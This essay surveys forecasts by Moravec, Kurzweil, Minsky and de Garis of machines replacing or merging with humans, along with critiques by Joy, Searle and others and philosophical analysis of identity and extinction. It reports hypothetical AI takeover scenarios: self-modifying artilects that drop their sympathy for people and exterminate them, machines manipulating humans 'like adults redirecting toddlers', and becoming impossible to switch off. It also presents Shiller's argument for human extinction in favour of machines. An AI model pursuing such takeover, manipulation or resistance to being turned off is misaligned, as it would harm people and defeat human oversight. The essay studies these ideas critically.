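Under the escape clause in Moravec's plan, anyone who merges must leave Earth, which makes merging very different from what Kurzweil described. Kurzweil's enhanced people stay on Earth and become the majority, while those without implants struggle to keep up. In Moravec's plan, the unenhanced keep the Earth and the vote. The emigrants join the side that wins in the long run, but they don't help the people at home stay in charge, because they no longer belong to the same society.

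Exes are not safe after they emigrate either, because their neighbours will eat any that fail to keep up. Blair printed an excerpt from the book Moravec was then writing, in which an expanding region of computing matter swallows everything it meets, including "early Exes in outbound starships". It re-creates them inside itself as simulations, and they may carry on without noticing.

### One outcome under two descriptions

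In the summary of *The Age of Robots*, Moravec treated replacement and merger as the same event, the arrival of robots that reason as people do. In his view, whether humanity has then produced a worthy successor or "transformed itself" depends only on the reader's point of view.

The robots in this passage have reached human intelligence by stages, through better computers and better programs, and none of them contains a copy of anybody's brain. Humanity has "transformed itself" only as a line of descent that includes whatever human beings have made. In the same way, a family may truthfully say that it moved to America in the 1920s even though the grandparents died in Europe, but this would not have comforted them.

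A woman who uses the escape clause has a better claim to have transformed herself, at least if the pattern view is right, because her own mind continues in the new body. The robots in the summary continue nobody's mind, so in the ordinary sense they have replaced people. Moravec moved easily between the two senses. In the Platt interview he defended the robots as "a continuation of us", and a little later said that people could survive disasters "by changing ourselves". His indifference to the distinction may help explain why he could tell the Stanford audience in 2000 that Kurzweil had already said almost everything he would have said.

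### Minsky's refusal to separate "us" from "them"

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) for a process that starts inside the human body. He argued that medicine could not extend human life indefinitely, because cells make random errors in too many ways for the body to correct. Doctors would therefore replace failing organs one after another. The brain would need different treatment, because a person given someone else's brain would lose the knowledge that made up his identity.

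Minsky expected researchers to find out how each region of the brain works and then invent ways to extend it. They might connect the additions through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. In time they would learn to replace every part, which he described as "making ourselves into machines". A working copy would need to reproduce only enough of what each part does to have the right effects on the other parts.

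Minsky also thought a lifetime's memories would take up little room. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments on how much people remember of what they read, see and hear. No one in these experiments retained more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day would acquire about three billion bits in a hundred years, less than a compact disc held. Minsky admitted that the experiments did not much resemble real life and that nobody had good estimates for skills such as painting or skiing.

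Immediately after predicting that people would make themselves into machines, Minsky asked whether this meant that machines would replace them. He answered that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". That answer is reasonable for a person who replaces their brain with machinery piece by piece, but Minsky went on to discuss minds that had not begun as people. Engineers could design these "mind-children" to think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem like a year to them. He asked how many to make, what they should know and who should choose their characteristics. These questions arise only because the mind-children would be new individuals, separate from their makers.

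The subtitle and ending of Minsky's *Scientific American* article describe the robots differently. The magazine introduced the article with the answer "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains", which makes the robots former people. In his closing paragraph, Minsky wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

### De Garis's war over building superior machines

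In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, Hugo de Garis (1990) shared Moravec's expectations about technology but had little of his calm. De Garis led a group in Kyoto that was trying to build artificial brains. He called a machine far more intelligent than humans an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and predicted that the main political question of the twenty-first century would be whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species.

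De Garis accepted that engineers could build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient. He worried about machines that experiment on their own design. Every mind judges everything else by some top-level structures, and it has nothing higher by which to judge those. If an artilect altered them, he thought, the only test left might be whether the new version survived. Such changes are partly random, and one could remove whatever sympathy for people the designers had put in. An artilect short of materials might then decide to get rid of the inferior species that used the most of them. He pointed out that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms.

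He dismissed Asimov's laws for the same reason, considering them unsuitable for machines that change themselves at random, while Moravec relied on an elaborate version of them to protect retired humans. Moravec also expected built-in laws to lose their force among the machines in space, but he thought they would hold on Earth long enough to give people a few pleasant generations.

De Garis expected the public to foresee the danger and split over it. The "Cosmists" would want to build artilects because they believed humanity had a duty to begin the next stage of evolution. The "Terras", whom he later called Terrans, would do whatever it took to stop them and keep humans dominant on Earth. He doubted that anyone could enforce a ban without a world government, because each military power would fear that its rivals were building more intelligent soldiers.

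De Garis suggested that one way out was to send the Cosmists to a distant planet and let them suffer the consequences there. This resembles Moravec's escape clause, but de Garis saw that the Terrans might refuse the bargain because the artilects could come back. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), a message to an internet mailing list, Hal Finney compared the two forecasts. Moravec expected machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time while they developed, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, and the Cosmists to arm themselves as fast as they could. De Garis argued in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) that the Terrans would be willing to exterminate the Cosmists because the survival of the species was at stake.

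De Garis later added a third party, the Cyborgists, who want to become artilects themselves. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he expects the Terrans to fight them too, in a war in the second half of this century that could kill billions of people. It makes no difference to a Terran whether a superior machine used to be a person, since either kind could wipe out the human species. People who merged with machines would therefore not bring the two sides together.

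The forecast of a war over building artilects assumes that people will recognise the decision when it arrives. In Moravec's story they never face a clear decision, because the technology comes as a series of useful products and the machines that matter develop out of sight. A war is likely only if the danger is obvious well before the artilects are too strong to fight.

### What happens to people who stay human

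In Moravec's account, people live well at first. Freed from work, they scatter from the big cities into small communities, some of which imitate an earlier period as the Amish do. They keep the vote, which he called "one of the very few advantages humans retain", and use it mainly to protect their pensions. But companies competing for their business study human psychology in ever greater detail and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". *Robots* (1999), an article on *Robot* in The Futurist, reported his suggestion that people might end up with the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

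Some would change their minds late and apply to leave. Moravec thought the established Exes would routinely eat them. He compared these latecomers to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea while birds swoop down on them. A few might get past the Exes, and others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance.

He described to Platt a kind of afterlife for those who never left. The machines would be curious about their origins, as people are about the beginnings of life, and could re-create human civilisation in a simulation, down to the atoms, with little effort. He thought they could do this many times, so anyone alive today was probably already in a simulation. People who accept the pattern view may count this as survival, but the simulated people would exist only as long as the machines found them interesting.

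Minsky said almost nothing about people who keep their original brains. He expected most people to be "fearful of change" and others to want to escape their limits, but he did not describe how the two groups would live together. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. He found their resignation worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous.

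De Garis gave human beings the worst prospects and also, in one version, the best. They might die in the war, or artilects might exterminate them afterwards. But he thought it more likely that advanced artilects would lose interest in a "provincial little planet" because they had so many other stars to choose from. Human beings would then keep the Earth, though they could never be sure that the artilects would stay away.

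## The case against both endings

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, his cover essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000) argued that engineers might be creating the tools for a technology that would replace the human species, and that they should give up the most dangerous research. He thought Moravec's forecast meant extinction, and he did not want humanity's survival to depend on whether superior machines lost interest in the Earth. He also doubted that people who merged with machines, as Kurzweil expected, would still be human.

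Joy devoted only a few sentences to that doubt. The philosopher John Searle and Roger Penrose had already argued for it in more detail, in reviews of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books.

### The conversation in the bar

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Joy was sitting with Searle, who studied consciousness at the University of California, Berkeley. Kurzweil and Searle had been on a panel together that day, and they continued their argument at the table. As Joy recalled it, Kurzweil said that people "were going to become robots or fuse with robots or something like that", and Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

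Until then Joy had regarded sentient robots as science fiction. He took the forecast seriously because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor, and he read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. He was most disturbed by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with his bombs and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions simply because machines made better ones. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite kept control instead, everyone else would be superfluous and could hope at best for the life of a domestic animal. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

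Joy found further support in Moravec's *Robot*. When a land bridge joined North and South America, Moravec wrote, the northern mammals took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. In a completely free market, robots would do the same to people by competing for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. The taxes Moravec proposed would only delay this. Joy called the passage a "textbook dystopia".

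Twenty years of trying to make computers reliable had made him more pessimistic still, and he believed that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He also pointed out that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves, so one accident might spread without limit. These are good reasons to expect disasters, but they have less bearing on whether merging would be a loss even if the engineering went well.

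### Hillis's assurance and Joy's doubt

Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries over dinner with Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, whose scientific knowledge he respected above anyone else's. Speaking of Kurzweil's scenario in particular, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not entirely surprised, because Kurzweil's book quoted Hillis as saying that if he could live to 200 in a body of silicon, "I'll take it".

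Hillis was probably right about how people would react. But people can get used to a gradual change and still lose something by it, as a man does when he goes deaf over thirty years.

Joy asked what the chances were that people who had moved into their technology would "thereafter be ourselves or even human". He thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any sense that people understand, and that the robots would "in no sense be our children". Joy was rejecting Moravec's favourite comparison, although the passage is about Kurzweil's scenario. He evidently saw little difference between a robot that someone had moved into and one that engineers had built from scratch.

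Max More's complaint that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's scenario is wrong. Joy reported Hillis's remark about merging, called downloading one of the two dreams of robotics, and gave his reason for distrusting it. Later in the essay he objected to the goal itself, on grounds that would hold even if uploading worked perfectly. He borrowed from the French writer Jacques Attali a distinction between several utopias that people have pursued, including eternity and fraternity. He thought Kurzweil had chosen eternity, and he preferred fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others.

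More had evidently noticed some of this. In the same Extropy Institute essay he called Joy's comments about losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand" and left his answer for a separate response. He also misreported the conversation that had alarmed Joy, naming Kurzweil's companion as Moravec instead of Searle, who had said that merging could not work.

More would have had a stronger argument if he had complained that Joy's discussion was thin. Joy considered only the end of Kurzweil's story, when people leave their brains behind, and barely mentioned the decades of implants that come before it. Joy also did not consider More's view that absorbing the machines would make them less dangerous.

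### Searle on simulated minds

Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, but replied that they were irrelevant to consciousness. Searle argued that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that a computer simulating those processes has only a model of them, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza.

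Searle relied on his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer also only handles symbols according to rules, so running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He also would not accept a machine's statement that it was conscious as evidence, since he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

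He remarked that anyone thinking of moving into a computer ought to wonder whether it would be conscious. He did not spell out what follows if it is not. Suppose a woman has her brain scanned by the method that destroys it slice by slice. The computer that runs the result has her childhood memories and thanks the technicians, but it experiences nothing. She has died, not merged with a machine. Her family may never find out, because the program will keep telling them that she is well.

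Kurzweil defended himself against this with his imagined patient Jack, who is gradually replaced by implants. Searle called this a slippery-slope argument. He replied that Kurzweil was now giving up his main thesis, that people will be "software, not hardware", because an implant works through what its hardware does to the nerves. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of other materials, as long as it had the same power to cause consciousness. His argument therefore counts against uploading but not against every form of merging. On his view, a person could survive with a brain of artificial parts if researchers ever learned what those parts had to do, though he thought they had "very little idea".

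Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that May. He said he had described a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's causal powers, not a simulation or a duplicate of the brain. He compared this to a properly designed artificial stomach, which would digest the pizza. He also argued that the man in the Chinese Room is only a small part of a system and that the whole system understands, just as Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did.

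In his rejoinder, Searle called "functionally equivalent" ambiguous. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it gives, but not in the conscious thoughts that go with doing arithmetic. He insisted that if the man in the Chinese room cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, the whole system cannot either.

The artificial stomach helps Searle more than Kurzweil, since it would have to break down real food, which no program can do. Kurzweil's remark about neurons is harder to dismiss, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, and Searle restated his view about the system without separately arguing for it. Moravec (1999) took Kurzweil's side in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, calling the Chinese Room "hoary" and blaming it on old philosophical intuitions that conflict with the new sciences of the mind.

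Searle and Kurzweil's concessions may matter more than their disagreement to someone deciding whether to upload. Searle admitted that he could not prove a computer was not conscious. Kurzweil wrote that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively. If both were right, the woman's family could not learn from any test, before or after the operation, whether she had survived it.

### Penrose and Weizenbaum on *Mind Children*

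Penrose had raised a similar problem in February 1990, in a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. In a scene he called "horrific," a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. The patient can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original, and feels no difference. Penrose doubted that this would prove anything. A patient might well fail to notice the loss of a small piece of brain, and as the surgeon removed more, there would be less of the patient left to notice. Awareness could fade without anyone reporting it. If that is possible, Hillis's prediction that people will get used to gradual change is not reassuring, because a patient who was slowly disappearing would get used to it too.

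Penrose also saw that, if Searle was right about consciousness, Moravec's robots could outperform people without being conscious, and the planet would come under the rule of "insentient robots". On that view the same objection defeats both endings, since neither the uploads nor the mind children would have any experiences. Penrose himself did not expect this. He believed that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate, so machines would never truly understand anything and people would remain in charge.

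Joseph Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, was much angrier. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial intelligence as the final solution of the human question"), a lecture he gave in Austria in 1990, presented Moravec's *Mind Children* as a plan for the disappearance of humanity. He did not think the plan was technically possible. He said he feared the idea rather than the robots, because if people came to believe that a human being is only a pattern, and that little would be lost when the species vanished, even a nuclear war might seem less terrible to them. He had read about 25 reviews of the book, and by his account every reviewer asked whether the forecast was feasible and none saw this danger.

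Platt reported that Weizenbaum considered Moravec's book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum later explained to the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, in an interview in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, that he was not calling Moravec a Nazi. He saw in both a contempt for human beings as they are and a fantasy of a perfect new man. The comparison is still unfair in one important respect, because Moravec did not propose killing anyone and wanted people to retire in comfort.

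### Relinquishment

Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger before settling on his own proposal. Humanity might spread into space, but he asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind. Engineers might build defences, such as a swarm of microscopic machines to hunt down dangerous ones, but the swarm might attack living things by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body it protects.

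Joy concluded that the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, in which people would stop developing technologies that were too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. It did so because the weapons took great effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them. International treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on developing biological weapons in secret.

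Joy knew that inspection would be harder this time. Companies were developing the new technologies commercially, so inspectors would need to see their trade secrets. In return, he suggested new protections for intellectual property. He also proposed that scientists and engineers adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

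He never listed the research that would have to stop. He did not mean all genetic engineering, because he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. But because he left the boundary vague, his critics could assume the ban would be very wide.

### What the replies to Joy answered

Max More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero". Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though the weapons are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He could not imagine six billion people agreeing to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military power. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would mean "disarming the responsible" and leaving the most powerful tools to people full of hatred or authoritarian ambition. He wanted open societies to develop the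 technologies faster so that they could defend themselves.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he argued that banning a broad field such as nanotechnology would only drive the work underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For instance, engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and would make any self-copying machine they did build fetch its instructions from a secure central computer.

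Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he said that people cannot tell even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society, but Joy wanted them to judge technologies that did not yet exist.

These are strong objections to the policy, and Joy had no good answer to the problem of enforcement. But they don't address his worry about lost humanity, which could be justified even if the policy wouldn't work.

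More and Kurzweil also accused Joy of abandoning the sick. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that research on bioengineered treatments was over because someone might misuse it. More pointed to people who were regaining their sight or hearing through implants, and to the billions who would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies could cure. This is a strong argument against any ban that would cover medicine, but it does little to defend uploading, because a patient cured of cancer is as human as before and has no need to be uploaded.

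More's remark about "serial extinction" came closer to Joy's worry. If everyone now alive will die anyway, keeping people as they are saves none of them. But this argument supports uploading only if people survive the process, which Joy and Searle doubted.

More also questioned whether humanity in its present form was worth preserving. In the Extropy Institute essay he quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who says that cautious people ask how man may be preserved, while Zarathustra alone asks how man shall be overcome. More placed Joy among the cautious. This answers the worry about lost humanity by welcoming much of the change that Joy feared. M. E. Smith had predicted such a reaction in a message quoted in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), which said that many members of an internet mailing list would disagree with Joy because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented".

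*Why the future needs Bill Joy* responds to Joy's question about copied people by arguing that an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be just as human as a clone or a baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. That seems right, but such a copy is made of flesh, and Joy was asking about people who had become machines. He had also asked whether they would still be themselves, and the comparison with a clone doesn't answer that, because a clone is fully human but a different person from the original.

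## Did the difference matter morally?

Joy asked whether people who moved into machines would still be themselves. If so, merging would keep alive billions of people who would die in comfortable retirement if machines replaced them. If not, Kurzweil's future would contain copies of dead people and Moravec's would contain machines that were never people, and the moral difference between the two would be much smaller.

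People also disagree about what is worth saving. A mother may care most that her children live. Another person may want human beings to always exist, whoever they are, and a third may care only that the future contains good minds. These three people could agree on every fact and still rank the two endings differently.

To compare the endings fairly, we will assume that both go well. Uploading works as Kurzweil described, and Moravec's retired humans live out their lives with their needs met. We will also assume that machines can be conscious, since if Searle was right about programs, neither the uploads nor the robots would experience anything.

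### Whether anyone survives the move

Moravec named the two main positions in *Mind Children*. Body-identity holds that a person survives only while the body's material continues. He preferred pattern-identity, which defines the person as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and treats the flesh as replaceable machinery. Some people object that a quick scan would make only a copy and leave the real person in the old body. Moravec called this an "understandable misconception" and joked that the owner should dispose of the old body properly.

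Kurzweil took the objection more seriously. In his prologue, the man who has walked out of the scanner calls the mind in the computer "an impostor, a different person". He still has his body and his toothache, and if someone threatened to shoot him, knowing that the computer was running well would not reassure him.

A defender of the pattern view can reply that the man now continues in two places. But the two will soon have different memories and may come to dislike each other, so it is odd to call them one person. The defender might say instead that a person survives only when the pattern has a single continuation. Then the man's survival in the computer depends on whether his old body is still alive in another room.

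The philosopher Susan Schneider pressed this difficulty in *Artificial You* (2019), using a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition, pays to have his mind copied into an android, then finds that he is still in his old body. Schneider argued that a pattern cannot be enough to make someone a particular person, because two beings can share it. One could also require that a person follow a continuous path through space, as ordinary objects do. That would rule out the duplicate, but it would also rule out uploading, because a file sent to a computer does not travel as a person does.

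Schneider had a separate worry about gradual merging, which was that enhancements change the pattern. A woman who triples her memory and deletes a bad habit no longer has the mind she had, and the pattern view includes no rule for how much change is too much. Schneider recommended "metaphysical humility", which in practice means not staking one's life on a disputed theory.

A woman of fifty thinks very differently from the girl she was at five, and nobody thinks the girl has died. But that change took forty-five years and happened in one brain, so it is a poor guide to whether a person would survive if their mind doubled in capacity every year.

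Kurzweil's later essay *Who am I + What am I* concedes that gradual replacement ends the same way as sudden replacement, with a new person and no old one, so it "also means the end of me". Kurzweil then notes that his body replaces its own material all the time, and asks whether someone else who merely resembles him is constantly taking his place. If so, uploading does a person no more harm than ordinary life does. But his promise of an end to death then loses much of its appeal, because the person who makes a backup today will no longer exist when it is used.

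The uploads' own agreement is not evidence that they survived, because they would reach the same verdict whether or not uploading kills people. In chapter 6 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that the new person will have no doubts and will be glad his old self "took the plunge", because otherwise he would not exist. Molly, the book's imaginary reader, has moved into a computer by 2099. When Kurzweil raises the issue, she tells him that her side settled it at least twenty years earlier, and he answers that she would naturally think so now.

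### Parfit's answer to the man in the scanner

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit had discussed almost the same case fifteen years before Kurzweil's book, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from the book, a scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's brain and body and sends the blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. Parfit observed in *The unimportance of identity* that some people think this is merely the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller has made a terrible mistake.

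In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth. Most people say that in this case he has not gone anywhere and the man on Mars is a copy, although the machine on Mars has done exactly what it did in the first version. According to Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), these two cases convinced Parfit that identity is not what matters.

Parfit supposed that the scanner had damaged the traveller's heart, so that he would die within days. His replica would bring up his children and write the book he had planned. But Parfit thought that what people have reason to care about is a set of psychological links, such as memory and character, and the replica has all of them. He called these links Relation R, which Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes as psychological connectedness and continuity "with any cause". Parfit (1987)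 concluded that the traveller's prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival", though he admitted that he found this hard to believe even while accepting the theory behind it.

On Parfit's view, a defender of uploading can concede that the copy is a different person and still defend uploading. The man in Kurzweil's prologue may be right that the copy is someone else and still have little reason to mind dying, provided the copy carries on with his life.

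This helps less with the later stages of merging, because psychological links come in degrees and Parfit thought weaker links gave less reason for concern. By 2099 Molly has joined minds with George, a machine intelligence who was once her companion, and she says his mind was much the larger. She keeps her old personality because it has "a lot of sentimental value", but her favourites among her other personalities are some that George invented. One could say that Molly has survived and grown, or that a machine has absorbed her and kept her old personality for sentimental reasons.

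Robots built from scratch have no such links to anybody, so Parfit offers no comfort to people who expect replacement. But he also argued that if the boundaries between people are less deep than they seem, morality should give less weight to the fact that each person has a separate life to lead. That would narrow the moral difference between the two endings. Steuwer rejects this step. If Steuwer is right, a reader can agree with Parfit about copies and still hold that replacing someone with a happier stranger wrongs that person.

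### Six verdicts

The table pairs each of the two views of survival with each of three answers about what has value. Here, the bodily view means that a person cannot survive without his or her living brain, and merger has Kurzweil's full sense, in which people end up as software.

| What has value | If the pattern view is right | If the bodily view is right |
|---|---|---|
| The particular people alive now | Merger is better, because they go on living; under replacement they die, though in comfort | Replacement is better, because uploading kills people who could have lived out their lives |
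| Humanity as a kind | Merger is better only if the survivors still live in recognisably human ways | Replacement is better if it leaves some humans alive, since the uploads are only copies |
| Good minds of any origin | Neither is better in itself; whichever ending has the better lives wins | The same, since it does not matter whose lives they are |

Merger is clearly better than replacement in only one of the six cells, the one Kurzweil and Max More were writing about. They more or less took the pattern view for granted and cared a great deal about whether they themselves would die.

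In the cell to its right, the usual ranking is reversed. If people need their brains to survive, a world in which everyone uploads kills everyone on the day of the scan, and Moravec's long retirement is much kinder. A healthy woman of thirty would lose fifty years or more, while a man with a week to live would lose only that week and might reasonably take the chance. Parfit's argument would also reverse this verdict for anyone able to believe it, because a copy would then be nearly as good as survival.

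None of this counts against modest implants, which leave the living brain in place. The decades of partial merging in Kurzweil's forecast are therefore much easier to defend than its final stage.

### Agar on what the species would lose

In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended parents who wanted to enhance their children, within limits. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against radical enhancement, and Kurzweil was one of his main targets. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities to "levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings".

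Agar argued that experiences have value relative to a species. In his view, human friendships and art matter to humans, and there is no evidence that radically enhanced people would still care about them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had expected such people to still enjoy quantum physics and chess. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sided with Agar, remarking that few people take much pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do.

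If Agar is right, merging can destroy what matters even when everyone survives it. A man might live until 2099, remember his marriage perfectly, and no longer understand why anyone would want to be married. His survival would then do little to preserve humanity as a kind, and he would differ from one of Moravec's robots mostly in his history.

Agar's argument is limited because it makes value relative. The enhanced man has values too, and from his position they are as good as anyone's. Agar gives people a reason not to become like the enhanced man, but no neutral reason to think the universe is worse for containing him. Somebody in the bottom row of the table can therefore agree with most of the book without changing their mind.

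Agar also argued that uploading is too risky, using an argument modelled on Pascal's wager. If Searle is right, a woman who uploads loses everything. If Searle is wrong and she declines, she loses only the extra benefits of being a machine, since medicine may by then extend her biological life as well. Agar concluded that uploading is irrational as long as there is any real chance that it kills. Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that this rule can't guide anyone, because too many ordinary actions carry some chance of death. That is a fair criticism, though there are good statistics on how often people die driving, and nobody could collect such statistics on uploading.

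### Shiller's case for replacement

Few philosophers have argued that people ought to choose replacement. Derek Shiller did in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017), on the grounds that the machines' lives would be better than human lives. Moravec never made that argument. He had told people to welcome the machines because they would share human values.

He assumed that engineers could build minds with every morally important feature of human ones, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumed that they could fairly easily leave out human failings, such as cruelty, desires that nothing can satisfy, and bodies that wear out.

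Shiller added the moral principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. He defended it by comparison with climate change. Most people think it is wrong to keep warming the planet for profit, even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the warmer world could complain that the warming had left them worse off. If it is wrong to make the future worse in such cases, Shiller saw no good reason to deny that people should make it better.

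Shiller argued that land, energy and materials are limited and would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures, so humanity should arrange its own extinction. He ruled out force and suicide, and suggested that each generation could be smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of their artificial offspring. He called this "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but did not claim that anyone has a strict duty to do it or that anybody should stop people from having children.

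Shiller answered the objection that struggle and imperfection make human lives worthwhile by pointing out that parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that paying off the debts will mean more later. If some hardship does improve a life, designers could give their creatures the right amount, and humans are unlikely to have received exactly that amount by accident. He suggested keeping a token number of humans in small communities to satisfy those who value variety.

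He also considered the suggestion that people should perfect themselves instead, which is close to the case for merging. He thought starting from scratch would be easier than repairing a body and mind that had not evolved to be easy to fix. Human beings would in any case still need farmland and living space.

That reply works against medicine and genetic engineering but not against Kurzweil, whose people are software and need no food. Only its claim that old minds bring old vices with them still applies to him. A jealous man would still be jealous after uploading until someone edited the jealousy out, and after enough editing we would have to ask, as Schneider does, whether he still existed.

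Shiller's own principle also weakens his argument here. It applies only when existing people would lose comparatively little, so his argument requires that humanity can die out in relative comfort. If the pattern view is right and uploading works, comfort is not enough, because people who stepped aside would give up centuries of further life. The principle would then no longer clearly apply. The argument for replacement is therefore strongest if merging is impossible.

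Agar and Shiller disagree most sharply about prejudice. Shiller compared attachment to the human species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Agar had already rejected this comparison. He argued that racism harms people who exist, whereas a preference for human beings over machines that nobody has built yet, which he called "mere existential prejudice", harms no one. Agar's argument is stronger as long as the machines remain imaginary, but it no longer holds once they exist and can suffer.

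John Danaher took a milder position than Shiller. He argued in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could make present lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after people now alive have died. A novelist or a cancer researcher works partly for those who will come later. Those successors could include artificial offspring as well as human grandchildren, so Danaher's argument does not require humans to die out.

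Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He added that people could choose to regard the successors as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Like Moravec in 1993, Sutton put the two endings in one sentence and left the difference to the observer's attitude, but attitude does not settle whether a person who is about to die would survive as her successor.

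### Extinction with and without successors

In *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of ideas about the subject, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which the human species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. These terms make the disagreement easier to state. Moravec's ending is terminal but not final, and so is Kurzweil's if the last people with neurons eventually upload or die.

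Merger and replacement, then, involve nearly the same extinctions. Torres has a further category, phyletic extinction, for a species that disappears by evolving into another, and merger fits it better than replacement does. But a lineage can evolve without any of its members surviving, as happened with the ancestors of birds. Calling merger a phyletic extinction therefore implies that the successors descend from humans, but not that anybody alive today is among them.

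Torres also described normative extinction, in which humanity has successors but they lack something essential, such as consciousness. People in the bottom row of the table don't mind who inherits the future as long as the heirs have good lives, so the outcome they ought to fear most is a civilisation of machines without consciousness, which could result from either merging or replacement.

In *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (2025), a Truthdig essay, Torres applied these ideas to technologists who hope that digital beings will take over from humanity, and treated that hope as a way of favouring human extinction. The charge is accurate if extinction means terminal extinction. A believer in uploading will object that he wants to save people, but whether this is a defence again depends on whether people survive being uploaded.

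Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and some philosophers hold that only the process can be bad. On that view, the painless fading away of humanity that Moravec described might not be a tragedy, while a merger with machines that people joined out of fear of falling behind could be a serious wrong, even if it ended well.

### The human share of a merged world

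Kurzweil's figures for 2099 give some idea of how much of a merged world would still be human. Leaving quantum computers aside, Molly puts the total computing capacity at about 10⁵⁵ calculations per second. Kurzweil's notes explain where this comes from. He assumed a trillion virtual persons with $1 million of computing each, at a time when $1,000 buys 10⁴⁰ calculations per second. He put a human brain at about 10¹⁶. For ten billion people who still think only with their brains:

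10¹⁰ brains × 10¹⁶ calculations per second = 10²⁶ calculations per second

10²⁶ ÷ 10⁵⁵ = 10⁻²⁹

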